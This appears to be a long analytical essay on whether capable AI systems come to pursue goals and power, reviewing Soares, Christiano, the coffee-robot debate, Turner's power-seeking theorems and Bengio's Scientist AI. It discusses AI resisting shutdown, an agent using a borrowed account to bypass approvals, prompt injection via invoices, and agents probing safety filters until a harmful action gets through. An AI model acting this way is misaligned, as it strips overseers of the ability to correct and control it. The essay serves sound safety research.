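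Instability matters most for the danger that the capability-gain view describes, because an agent whose aim shifts with the wording of a file would struggle to carry out a harmful plan for weeks while people tried to stop it. But instability also makes ordinary accidents more likely, and it would let a criminal redirect the bank's agent with a sentence hidden in an invoice. Developers have strong commercial reasons to remove it, since customers want agents that stick to the job. If Perrier and Bennett are right that greater stability reduces versatility, developers can't do so without making their products less useful. Otherwise, instability will offer less protection against harmful plans as the products improve.

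## The case that greater capability brings the pursuit of outcomes

On the capability-gain view, customers who want an agent that sticks to the job are asking for a system that pursues an outcome. Two arguments support this view. The argument about long tasks is that nothing can finish a hard job in an unpredictable world unless it keeps returning to its target. The argument about instrumental subgoals is that a system that keeps returning to its target has reason to stay switched on and gain resources, almost whatever that target is. One can accept the first argument and reject the second, and they raise quite different worries.

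### Returning to the target

In 2023, AI systems were poor at long-horizon tasks, such as large engineering projects of a new kind or a series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing, and they didn't seem to want much. Nate Soares (2023) argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that these were more or less the same fact. He was replying to people who took the apparent lack of wanting as good news and asked when those who had warned about "agents" would change their minds.

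Soares, who works on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that an AI "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. This describes only the AI's behaviour, and he makes no claim about its feelings or internal workings. His example, taken from his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a blender. People don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it removed the oranges someone had put in it, went to the pantry for apples by itself and found a socket.

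The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Long tasks in the real world run into surprises that nobody can list in advance.
2. A system that drifts to a new target whenever it meets a surprise won't reliably reach the one it started with.
3. A system that reliably finishes such tasks must therefore notice obstacles, get past them and turn back towards the same target.
4. Doing this across a wide range of obstacles is wanting, in the behavioural sense.

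The last step is a definition, and Soares admits that the point seems almost tautological to him. The premise about surprises gives it some content. If a planner could foresee everything, it could write out every command on the first day, and a simple machine could then execute the list without any target. In a comment quoted in the discussion below the essay, Soares explained why this doesn't work. Suppose a biologist plans 20 experiments, one after another, and each can turn out in three ways. A complete plan would have about 3.5 billion branches, and she would have to work out what to conclude from billions of results that she will never see. It is much easier to keep her in the laboratory and let her think about the results she gets. Similarly, a chess program can't print its moves before the game and has to run again on each new position.

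Soares treats wanting as a matter of degree. A chess program already has some of it, since it steers the game towards checkmate however its opponent plays. He also thinks humans have wants for a reason, since people set on a good meal will find something else to hunt when their usual prey dies out.

This is a reasonable argument that a target has to persist somewhere, but it doesn't have to be in the model. It could be in the prompt, or in the mind of a manager who gives the system a new instruction every morning.

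### Skill at finding means

Paul Christiano, another AI risk researcher, emphasised this gap in his reply to Soares. He agreed that more powerful systems are more likely to want things, but thought Soares had overstated the connection with long tasks. A system may be very good at answering "Which action would produce the most X?" without wanting X. If it can answer the same question about Y just as well, it has a general skill at working out what actions lead to, and the goal of X came from the question rather than the system.

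Anyone who can change the prompt can therefore change the agent's target. An agent that overcomes ten obstacles to put a diagram into a README file will work just as stubbornly to remove it if a user asks the next day. Christiano pointed out that arguments about AI risk depend heavily on people being unable to control or test for what an AI wants. An agent that wants whatever its prompt specifies meets Soares's definition of wanting, but it is not the kind of agent those arguments are about. Christiano added that the language model agents of 2023 already wanted things by that definition, so he couldn't see what Soares meant by saying that AI didn't seem to want things.

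Another commenter distinguished being able to pursue a goal from having one. A person can pursue almost any goal for a while without making it their own. A barrister argues persistently for whichever side hired her and drops the matter after the verdict. Soares's defenders replied that someone who answers a question or takes a case does so to serve further goals, such as earning a living. They expected that an AI good enough at hard and varied questions would also have further goals, and that answering questions probably wouldn't be its main one. But the barrister needs an income because she has a life outside the court. A model has no such need, so Soares's defenders still have to explain where its further goals would come from.

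Christiano's account of where a system's goals come from differs from Soares's. He thought that a system which earns a high reward in many contexts is likely to want reward, or something that reliably went along with reward during training. On this account, a model's goals depend on how developers train it, and much less on the length of its tasks. Every new model, including those that only do short tasks, would then be evidence about whether the account is right.

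The range of things a system steers also matters. One commenter observed that a chess program does nothing if its opponent knocks over the board or refuses to move its pieces. It can plan forty moves ahead, but only within chess. A system that makes long plans therefore doesn't necessarily try to influence anything outside its task. This is less reassuring for coding agents, because their tools can act on the same computers that people use to supervise them.

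### The model and the loop around it

Some participants answered Christiano by asking where to draw the boundary of the system. The language model alone shows no sign of a target, but the whole agent loop may return to the same outcome repeatedly. Similarly, a calculator has no goal of its own but can be part of a larger machine that has one.

This is a good answer to anyone who is reassured that the model inside is neutral, because the loop sends the payments and deletes the files. It doesn't fully answer Christiano, because if people wrote the target into the prompt or the surrounding software, they can read it there and change it. A commenter who sided with Christiano compared the model to an employee who thinks only about today's work and is repeatedly redirected by a manager with longer-term aims.

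The same commenter suggested a way to train such an employee. On a six-month project, for example, a human would review each hour of the model's work and rate how promising it looks for the project, and the model would be rewarded for these ratings instead of the final result. The model would then learn to do things that a reviewer would rate highly, which is a much shorter-term aim than the success of the project. It might perform worse as a result, since reviewers can't always recognise a good move. The commenter conceded that this arrangement would no longer be safe if most of an agent's ability came from extensive reinforcement learning and not from imitating people. That concession has become more important because developers now use reinforcement learning to train most commercial models.

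By the end of the exchange, the two sides were fairly close. One of Soares's defenders agreed that a system would be very safe if it wanted only what its prompt asked for and people could read its reasoning. He still counted such a system as wanting things, and proposed settling whether long tasks lead systems to have wants before asking whether people will be able to see and control those wants. That order is sensible, but nearly all of the danger then depends on the second question, which Soares's argument does little to answer.

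### A bet about novels

One critic asked for predictions that would distinguish Soares's theory from its rivals, and offered some. The critic gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 an AI would be able to write novels that readers in a blind comparison rated at least as highly as a random novel from an American bookshop. If so, the critic was 85% confident that an AI "basically as tool-like as GPT-4", OpenAI's main model in 2023, could do it. Together, these estimates imply about a 60% chance that a tool-like AI could write such novels by that date.

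The date has passed, but it is not clear who won. A contest between novels could have settled only the part about ability. The critic admitted to not knowing how to define "tool-like" in a way that Soares would accept, and another participant replied that this definition was almost the whole disagreement. Christiano also doubted that foreshadowing was a good test, since a writer can decide what will happen, note it down and add the hints afterwards.

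Christiano had also asked for a task that AI could not do until it started wanting things. A defender suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 to see whether it could come up with certain later ideas about what superintelligent machines should do. This would test originality, and it is hard to see why failing would show that the model lacked wants. Progress on ordinary tasks can support the theory only if some ordinary task could count against it. It would be better to test directly whether a system keeps the same aim when the task and the wording change.

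### Learning the wrong target

Soares also claims, with what he says is even less argument, that if a system has to pursue something to do well in training, this needn't be what its developers were training it for. Like Alexander, he points to evolution, which selected people for reproduction without making it their aim. He adds that an observer of early humans might have missed the difference until people invented birth control. One commenter doubted that a careful observer would have missed it, because people have been trying to avoid pregnancy for a very long time. An Egyptian medical text from about 1850 BC has recipes for contraceptives.

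There is also some experimental evidence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent also learned to value collecting keys, and when they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent, trained to harvest trees where they were plentiful, learned to chop as fast as it could and went on to cause deforestation in new surroundings. In both cases the behaviour had worked well in training, so the developers could not detect the problem from the reward.

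Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks these examples are weak evidence about advanced systems because the agents were so simple. Any current language model can explain why hoarding keys and leaving the chests shut is a mistake. Knowing what the keys are for removes one cause of the error but not every cause, since people often know what a rule is for and still follow their habits.

If a model has acquired a target of its own in this way, Christiano's point about prompts is weaker, because a new prompt may change what the system does in familiar cases without changing what it would do in an unfamiliar one. Soares argues that a system that can finish hard tasks is good at noticing and dealing with problems in its plans. This is alarming because when its developers realise that it has the wrong target and try to shut it down, "you're just another wrench", as he writes, meaning that the system would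 treat them as another problem to deal with.

This conclusion follows from the argument about long tasks only if the system would treat a person at the off switch the same way it would treat a missing file.

### The coffee robot

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would share certain drives. Bostrom developed this idea, known as instrumental convergence, in 2012. He argued that most goals share certain subgoals, including staying in existence, keeping the same goals, improving one's own abilities and acquiring resources. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, compares AI systems to drivers who are going to different places but nearly all have to stop for fuel.

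Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine with the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Even without malice or ambition, the machine might turn the whole planet, including the people, into computers, because more computers would help with the proof.

In 2019 the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at Facebook, criticised this way of thinking in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article in Scientific American. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in the history of primates. Intelligence provides the means to reach a goal but not the goal itself. Animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, which AI systems never went through. Even among animals, dominance seems to have more to do with testosterone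 than with intelligence. Orangutans are very clever and live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance.

This argument is a good reply to anyone who expects clever machines to behave like ambitious people, but it doesn't address Omohundro and Bostrom, who never claimed that machines would have instincts. Stuart Russell made this point when LeCun shared the article on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the argument that followed.

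Russell described a robot that gets a reward only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the human. Its best policy is to press the button, even though nobody has given it hatred, a love of power or an instinct for survival.

In this example, the robot earns a reward of 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it fails. If it does not disable the human, its expected reward is 1 minus the chance that the human switches it off. LeCun answered that designers would put safeguards in the objective, so the table also includes a penalty of 0.05 for disabling the human.

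| Chance that the human switches the robot off | Reward for leaving the human alone | Reward for disabling the human | The same with a penalty of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 1 | 0.95 |

Without a penalty, the robot does better by disabling the human in both rows, as Russell said. With the penalty, it leaves the human alone when the chance of interference is 1%, as LeCun said, but the same penalty is far too small when the human is very likely to switch it off. The robot gains more from disabling the human as the chance of being switched off rises, so a safeguard that works in ordinary use might fail when somebody is trying to stop the machine.

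Designers could raise the penalty above 1, and this robot would then never press the button. LeCun compared the worry to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true, but nobody has to build cars without brakes. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher in the discussion, similarly thought it would be odd to give a machine the ability to kill without also teaching it that coffee isn't worth a life. But the penalty covers only what the designers thought of. If the robot can also lock the kitchen door so that nobody can reach its switch, and there is no penalty for locking doors, it will lock the door. Zador suggested a similar measure, a forcefield around the off switch, as a harmless alternative to killing anyone. Russell replied that researchers are also trying to avoid machines that nobody can switch off.

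LeCun also said that the robot loses its interest in its own survival once it has delivered the coffee, and people can turn it off then. This is correct for a single cup. But people mostly want to stop a machine while it is doing something, and a robot with a standing order for coffee would keep that interest because it always has another cup to deliver.

Several other replies concerned whether the robot would win. LeCun said that machines are physically vulnerable, and that a second machine built only to neutralise a rogue one would beat it, given similar computing resources. Zador thought that attacking humans would be a poor plan for any robot that wasn't all-powerful, because humans would retaliate. These are reasons to expect that a sensible machine would often not resist, but they don't show that it would have no reason to resist. A machine that holds back only because it would lose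 may act differently once it is stronger.

LeCun gave Facebook as an example of how to correct a bad objective, since the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought the example proved his own point, because Facebook's designers had still given the wrong objective to a system that wasn't especially intelligent but reached billions of people. Both seem right. Clever people do choose bad objectives for powerful systems, and in this case they could replace one because the system did nothing to stop them.

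Yoshua Bengio, who acted as a sort of moderator, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem of misaligned values, while Russell wasn't willing to take the remaining risk. He added that people might release dangerous machines through stupidity or greed even if others knew how to build safe ones.

### Three cases out of four

Alexander Turner, who was then trying to prove a theorem about instrumental convergence, later called the debate confused. He thought the participants should have discussed how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, given an environment and some beliefs about the agent's goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) provides a way to do that.

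They use Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, the actions available to the agent in each state, and the probabilities of what happens next. The agent's goal is represented by a reward for each state. They leave the rewards unspecified and ask for what proportion of the possible ways of assigning rewards a particular action would be best.

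In a small example, an agent can either allow someone to shut it down, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Only the final outcome matters to it. Nobody knows its goal, so each of the four outcomes gets a value drawn independently from the same distribution, such as a random number between 0 and 1. Each outcome then has a one in four chance of being the best, so staying on is the better choice in three cases out of four.

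Staying on is best in more cases than shutdown because it can lead to more outcomes, not because the agent favours a particular outcome or especially dislikes shutdown. If staying on could lead to nine outcomes instead of three, it would be best in nine cases out of ten.

The same holds for any fixed set of four different values, such as 2, 5, 6 and 11. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four outcomes, and shutdown gets the 11 in only six of them. The theorems of Turner and colleagues rely on the same kind of symmetry. If one part of an environment contains a copy of another part plus something more, then going to the larger part is at least as good for most ways of assigning rewards. Environments where somebody can shut down or destroy the agent often have this structure, because nothing further happens after shutdown.

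The same idea leads to their definition of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure an agent's power in a state by taking the best result it could obtain from there under each goal and averaging over the distribution of goals, with an adjustment so that it gets no credit for where it already is. In the example, with values between 0 and 1, shutdown has an average value of 1/2, while the best of three outcomes has an average value of 3/4, so staying on gives the agent more power.

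This result usefully corrects the claim that only a human-like machine would resist shutdown. But it depends on several assumptions, and the example shows what happens when they do not hold.

Turner and colleagues assume that the agent follows an optimal policy, which means it always finds the best action. No trained language model does that. They relax the assumption in an appendix, but leave it to later work to connect their theory with the policies that real systems learn.

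The agent must also give weight to the future. If only the next state counts, shutting down and staying on each lead to one state, and each is best half the time. An agent that pursues only the next hour's rating would be closer to this case.

The goals matter most. The calculation treats every assignment of values as equally likely, but developers train a model to behave in particular ways, and they will try hard to make it accept shutdown. If they succeed, its goal will be one of the six assignments, out of 24, under which it accepts shutdown, and the other 18 will be irrelevant. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that with some distributions of goals the shutdown state has the most power. Their result is therefore a warning about what happens when developers have little control over a system's goals, but it does not estimate how much control they have.

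Finally, a reward function may describe a trained system's goal no better than a loss function does. Turner himself now considers it a serious mistake to treat reward as specifying the system's goal.

### From useful to pursued

Thorstad's main objection is that Bostrom's argument moves too easily between three claims of very different strength. The first is that power is useful for achieving a wide range of goals. The second goes further and says that a wide range of agents will pursue power. The third, which is much stronger, is that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control of its future. Predictions of catastrophe depend on the third claim, but many discussions include arguments only for the first.

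Thorstad uses himself as an example. Money would help with many of his goals, and he hopes to keep receiving his salary, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with several goals won't sacrifice all the others just because something is useful for one of them. Russell gave his coffee robot only one goal, so it has no others to hold it back.

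Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. States seek power, but it doesn't follow that they will destroy every competitor, since they may care at least a little about people elsewhere. An AI might likewise want some power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because states have fought many wars of conquest and have usually had rivals strong enough to stop them.

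A common argument for the catastrophic claim is that developers will build misaligned agents, meaning agents whose goals are undesirable to humans. Thorstad replies that this definition is far too broad, since it would include an agent that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea. To cause a catastrophe, an agent would have to care far too little about what happens to humans, or value something else so highly that a realistic amount of it would outweigh humans' loss of control.

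Thorstad thinks the usual evidence for such severe errors comes from systems with crude objectives. In one of his examples, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Russell imagines a superintelligent machine that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to speed up the trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he says is far from the best, and it refused on the grounds that the aim was to save lives and reduce suffering.

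That exchange counts against the picture of a machine that takes every instruction literally. But it is weak evidence about what an agent would do, because Thorstad named the terrible plan and asked for an opinion of it. In a long task, the agent would have to recognise a much less obvious harm among hundreds of steps, when causing it would help to finish the job. Thorstad also claims only that the existing arguments fail to establish catastrophic power-seeking, not that it won't happen.

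Other philosophers have examined individual items on Bostrom's list. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory to ask what an agent would tend to choose if its desires were random. He finds several biases, including one towards choices that leave less to chance and one towards keeping its existing desires. Of these two, only the second is on Bostrom's list. An agent that dislikes leaving things to chance might well avoid a fight with humanity, for much the same reason that Zador gave, so the first bias does not imply a bias towards taking over.

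*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects even the claim that a rational agent will protect its goals from change. The usual argument for this claim is that an agent that gives up a goal is less likely to achieve it. The paper objects that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to take the means to anything it wants. If someone stops wanting to be a doctor, for example, it isn't irrational for her to leave medical school. This seems right once she has changed, but it is less convincing beforehand, when she may have good reason to avoid a job that she knows would destroy her interest in medicine.

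Some human wants do come and go without a struggle. A participant in the discussion of Soares's essay compared them to a business that makes apple pies while they are profitable and closes when they aren't. Nobody in the business tries to keep it going for its own sake. Another participant answered that the owners still want money and status, which are much more stable wants. So a system could give up its subgoals easily and still protect the goals they served.

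The phrase "useful for a goal" is also problematic. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. One natural answer is that something promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but that requires an alternative to compare it with. A spare battery improves the coffee robot's chances compared with having no spare, but not compared with asking a colleague who is already at the coffee machine. Whether power promotes nearly every goal may therefore depend on the alternative chosen.

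In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts that it allows many predictions. Without knowing an agent's goals, one often can't say which of its options would give it more power. If one option brings money and another brings political office, each makes possible some things that the other doesn't, and which is more useful depends on what the agent wants to do.

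Tarsney says the argument is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. The counting example helps to explain why. If one option makes every outcome available, including all those the alternative offers, an agent has no reason to prefer the alternative, whatever outcome it wants. A coding assistant with access to a single folder is far from having such an option. How soon any system could come close depends on how quickly capability grows and whether it leads to power over people. Tarsney's result is therefore only modestly reassuring, because the argument is weakest for the systems that could do the least damage.

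### If only the argument about long tasks is right

Suppose long tasks require persistence, as Soares says, but persistent systems don't generally seek survival or power. The bank from earlier could then have an agent that keeps working to clear a backlog of invoices by Friday. If an approval form is holding it up, it might find and use a second account with approval rights. It isn't trying to become rich or protect itself, and it stops if a manager cancels the job.

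The bank would still face risks. The agent could do expensive damage on the way to a harmless target, and it would work just as persistently for a thief who got hold of its prompt. If training had given it a slightly wrong target, it would pursue that efficiently too. But the usual precautions would still work. The bank could restrict the agent's permissions, read its logs and turn it off, because the agent wouldn't prepare to prevent this. Damage would also tend to stay within each task, since the agent would have no reason to build up resources from one job to the next.

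However, it might be hard to make an agent persistent without also making it resist being switched off, since a shutdown halfway through a task would stop it from finishing. Steven Byrnes, who later reviewed Soares's essay and found most of it obvious, described three ways disaster might still be avoided. An AI could want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, and put integrity first when the two conflict. Developers could design an AI's desires so that it never wants to turn against them, even in new situations. Or people could choose not to build AI that pursues distant goals by itself, and keep humans involved in decisions. Byrnes thinks all three face plenty of challenges, and he criticises Soares for not discussing any of them.

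The barrister is an example of Byrnes's first possibility. She will work all night to win a case, but she won't bribe the judge, even if it would help and she wouldn't be caught. Researchers can look for similar limits in AI agents by giving them a long task and trying to stop them at different points, with different amounts at stake. If the coffee robot is a good model, resistance should increase as the threat to the task becomes more serious. An agent with a separate and stronger commitment to accepting correction would stop as readily one step before the end as at the beginning.

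## The proposal to build capable predictors that do not act

Byrnes's third suggestion, that people could choose not to build AI that pursues distant goals by itself, is now a research programme led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who moderated the argument about the coffee robot. Bengio shares most of the fears about agents held by proponents of the capability-gain view. But he thinks agency comes from particular ways of training and using a system, so developers could leave it out and keep the knowledge. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes him as saying that one can imagine "pure knowledge machines" with no self and no goals.

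In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call a capable predictor that does not act a Scientist AI. They divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (preferring one outcome to another when everything else is equal). A person with locked-in syndrome, however intelligent, has no affordances. They claim that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one should prevent most of the dangers of losing control. Their design removes goal-directedness and, as a precaution, most affordances, since the system can only output probabilities.

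### Explaining text instead of continuing it

Bengio and colleagues accept that a language model trained only to predict the next token has no goals of its own, but it still falls short of the machine Bengio wants. The people who wrote its training text had goals, and a model that accurately imitates a liar will produce lies. The model also estimates what somebody would write, not what is true. If the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" appears in the training text, that establishes only that someone wrote it.

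A Scientist AI would have two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories about what causes what and weights each one by how well it explains the data and how short it is. Each extra bit of length halves a theory's weight. The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and outputs the probability that the answer is right, averaged over the theories.

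Suppose two theories explain a factory's records equally well and have equal weight. One gives a new solvent a 2% chance of starting a fire and the other gives it a 40% chance. The inference machine should average the two and output 21%. An ordinary neural network could fit the records with either theory, so it might learn only the first and confidently output 2%.

Nobody can list every theory, so a neural network has to approximate the average. It can practise on imaginary cases that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, whose rules fit on a page, but playing it well takes a large network. A program that has the rules can generate as many practice games as its computers allow. Similarly, more computing power should bring the inference machine closer to the right probabilities without more data from the world. Bengio and colleagues admit that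 researchers have so far tried these methods only on short theories in narrow fields, with networks much smaller than today's leading models.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, explain how the system would separate claims from facts. Before training, software rewrites most text as a record that somebody said something. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. Whether the Earth is accelerating upwards is a separate, unobserved variable. The system must give this variable a probability and use it when explaining why the society made the statement. A user can then ask whether the claim is true rather than what a person would say about it.

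The 2026 paper sets out requirements for the rewriting software but doesn't supply an algorithm. It also makes the large assumption that "X is true" will keep its intended meaning in fields where the data consist almost entirely of people's claims. In physics, measurements can correct a system that has confused truth with expert opinion, but there are far fewer such corrections in history or politics.

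### Training without consequences

The loss in this design is zero only when the system gives every question the probability that follows from its starting assumptions and its data. The data are fixed before training begins, so the system can't lower its loss by changing the world. Bengio and colleagues call such training consequence-invariant. It rules out rewarding the system for the effects of its answers. Less obviously, it also rules out releasing several versions and keeping the one whose forecasts came true most often, because a version might achieve a good record by making the world easier to predict.

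A question has no single right answer if it assumes something that has a probability of zero. The answer is then zero divided by zero, so any number is equally correct, and a hidden tendency in the network could determine which one it gives without increasing the loss. Bengio and colleagues propose that the system reject such questions, along with those whose assumptions are extremely unlikely.

### A forecast that elects the winner

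Publishing a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose candidate A would get 51% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Suppose also that some voters like to back a winner, so a forecast that A will win adds four points to A's share and a forecast that A will lose takes four points away.

| Published forecast of A's share | A's actual share | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | – |
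| 51% | 55% | 4 points |
| 55% | 55% | 0 |
| 47% | 47% | 0 |

If developers trained a system to publish forecasts that match election results, it would learn not to forecast 51%, because publishing that figure would change the result. Two other forecasts would each prove exactly right if published, but they would lead to different winners. Both would be equally accurate, so a slight quirk of the network could decide the election.

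Bengio and colleagues suggest asking a counterfactual question instead: what share of the vote would A get if someone deleted the forecast before anybody read it? The only right answer is 51%. The system gains nothing by influencing votes, because the question is about a world in which nobody sees its forecast. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke had earlier proposed training for this by deleting some answers unread and scoring the system only on those.

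Asking for the counterfactual answer removes the system's incentive to influence the election, but publishing that answer can still influence it. If a newspaper prints the prediction that candidate A will get 51%, A will get 55%. The 2025 proposal therefore adds a second copy of the system, which predicts the effect of releasing the answer and withholds the answer if releasing it would sway an election. In other cases, people need the counterfactual answer. For example, officials deciding whether to evacuate a city need to know what a flood would do if nobody acted on the warning.

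The design in the 2026 paper also lets users ask what would happen after each possible announcement. The predictor would report that either forecast, 55% or 47%, would come true if announced, and a separate program would choose between them using rules that people have written and can inspect. A choice is still made, but by the people who write the rules instead of the predictor. For an election, it is hard to think of an acceptable rule other than publishing nothing.

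Bengio and colleagues use a simpler case to show that a predictor with no preference about the outcome could not make some of the forecasts that a system with a goal would make. A counter starts at 0 and moves one step left or right each turn. The published probability of a move to the right becomes the real probability, provided that it is between 25% and 75%, so any forecast in that range is accurate. A system with the goal of moving the counter to +10 would forecast 75% whenever the counter was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above. But a predictor that treats left and right alike must give mirror-image forecasts on the two sides of 0, which means forecasting 50% at 0, where the system with the goal would forecast 75%.

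They point out that a system that always pulls the counter back to 0 still meets the requirement, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection also depends on how many symmetries of this kind the world has, and they do not analyse this. For example, two election candidates usually differ in so many ways that it is hard to say what the mirror image of a victory would be.

### Memory and hidden agendas

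An agent needs somewhere to keep its goal and a record of its situation. A Scientist AI would start afresh with each question, so the same question would always get the same answer. A hidden agent might still work out its situation from the wording, so Bengio and colleagues advise leaving the AI itself out of questions where possible. Starting afresh offers less protection when questions are long, because a month of correspondence included in a question could serve as a memory, as the board does for a chess program.

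In 2016 Christiano raised another worry, that one of the world model's theories might contain an agent with its own agenda. Bengio and colleagues answer that a goal would make a theory longer. Each extra bit halves the theory's weight, so ten would divide it by 1,024, and a scheme for taking over the world would need many more than ten. Such a theory would probably also predict the data less well, because computing power used for scheming isn't available for prediction.

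This answer works for an honest theory with a goal added to it, but less well for a theory in which short, simple rules give rise to intelligent beings who predict accurately for as long as this helps them gain trust. Such a theory might be no longer than the honest one, and it would fit all the data collected so far. Bengio and colleagues say this threat needs more research.

### How rare a dangerous predictor would be

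All these safeguards assume a perfectly trained system, but real training is never perfect. The 2026 paper tries to show that an imperfect system is unlikely to be dangerous. It counts a predictor as dangerous if its answers would raise the probability of a specified harm above a set limit, even after passing through a safety filter.

The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is the largest proportion of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same loss, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that proportion. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies this proportion by no more than a thousand, the probability is at most one in a million.

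Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both numbers to be small. A predictor would usually have to underestimate the danger repeatedly, in answers that fit together, to cause a disaster that is hard to bring about by accident. Few random predictors would do that, and the training does not reward it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release from the non-profit Bengio set up to develop Scientist AI, describes the resulting chance as extremely small "under clearly stated conditions".

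The theorem's conclusion depends heavily on its conditions. The billion and the thousand above are made up, and real values would be difficult to measure because randomly initialised networks almost never have a low loss, which leaves no samples to inspect. Rarity among random networks is also limited reassurance, because good predictors are extremely rare too and training finds them. The theorem allows for this by comparing only predictors with similar losses. But if the machinery that makes a network good at prediction also tends to make it a planner, training could favour planners without explicitly rewarding planning. Bengio and colleagues discuss learned optimisers and treat this as an accidental correlation that has to stay within bounds. The mathematics cannot establish whether it does in real networks.

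The theorem does not cover harm from honest mistakes, misuse of accurate answers, prompt injection, or agents that somebody builds on top of the predictor.

### Asking for a plan

A manager who thinks of five plans and asks the system how likely each is to work has done the planning, but if the manager asks which plan would work, the system has to find one. Bengio and colleagues accept that having the system find a plan could introduce some agency, and that the usual dangers of instrumental goals could return even though nobody rewarded the system for reaching a goal.

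For example, suppose a bank has a backlog of invoices, and 90% of its clerks wait for each approval while 10% borrow a colleague's account to approve invoices themselves. Someone asks the predictor how a clerk probably proceeded, given that the backlog was cleared in time.

| Deadline | Success if the clerk waits | Success if the clerk borrows the account | Probability that a successful clerk borrowed it |
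|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 60% | 95% | 15% |
| Tomorrow morning | 1% | 90% | 91% |

The last column follows from Bayes's theorem. For the tight deadline it is 0.1 × 0.9 divided by the total chance of success, 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01. The prediction accurately reflects how people meet such deadlines, and the predictor has no goal involving the invoices. But anyone who uses its answer as an instruction will probably break the rules, and the harder the goal, the more likely this becomes.

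In such cases, Bengio and colleagues would also ask how likely the plan is to cause harm. The system would reject the plan if it were harmful under any plausible reading of the safety rules. Rejecting questions with very unlikely assumptions wouldn't be enough here, because clerks meet even the tight deadline about 10% of the time. So the estimate of harm has to be good, and people have to decide what counts as harm, which the 2026 paper calls a very difficult question about values.

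### Putting the predictor in a loop

A developer could easily turn a Scientist AI into an agent by putting it in an agent loop and repeatedly asking what a person with a certain goal would do next. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that someone might do it for military or economic purposes, or even by accident. They want technical safeguards, security and laws to prevent it.

The proposal therefore offers a different way of combining prediction and agency rather than showing that they will stay separate. The goal would be in software outside the predictor, where people could read and change it. Christiano thought Soares had overlooked this kind of control. The predictor would check each action before the software carried it out. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch and a Scientist AI forecasts the consequences. That paper treats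 the forecast as one part of a system that also includes independent verification and limits on what the agent can do.

Such a filter has to withstand an agent trying to get past it. If the filter wrongly approves one harmful action in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent, an agent that tries a thousand versions of a harmful action has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Bengio says the filter must be at least as smart as the agent. He and his colleagues also suspect that strong guarantees would require restricting how people build the agent, perhaps by making it out of a Scientist AI too.

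### LeCun's planner

Yann LeCun, who defended safeguards in the coffee robot debate, also wants AI to learn a model of the world, but he wants the AI to use that model to choose actions. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a system in which a world model predicts the results of possible actions and a separate module scores how undesirable those results are. The system then searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted score. Designers build in some of the scoring rules, including penalties for dangerous behaviour, and the system can't change them. LeCun has called this approach objective-driven AI.

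Such a machine is an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense and is not designed to avoid agency. Its appeal is that people write part of its objective and can inspect it, whereas a language model's tendencies are spread across billions of parameters. But the built-in penalties could have the same gaps as the coffee robot's, and people do not write the whole objective, because part of the cost module learns from experience.

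A planner searches for the actions that seem best according to its world model, so it may also pick ones that seem good only because the model is wrong. Bengio and colleagues call these "false treasures" and think that a system needs to consider several theories to avoid them. If a shortcut is safe under nine theories but would kill someone under a tenth, a planner that uses only the most likely theory may take it. LeCun's planner could also consider several theories, so the two designs are more compatible than LeCun and Bengio's disagreement about risk suggests.

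### Whether agents will win anyway

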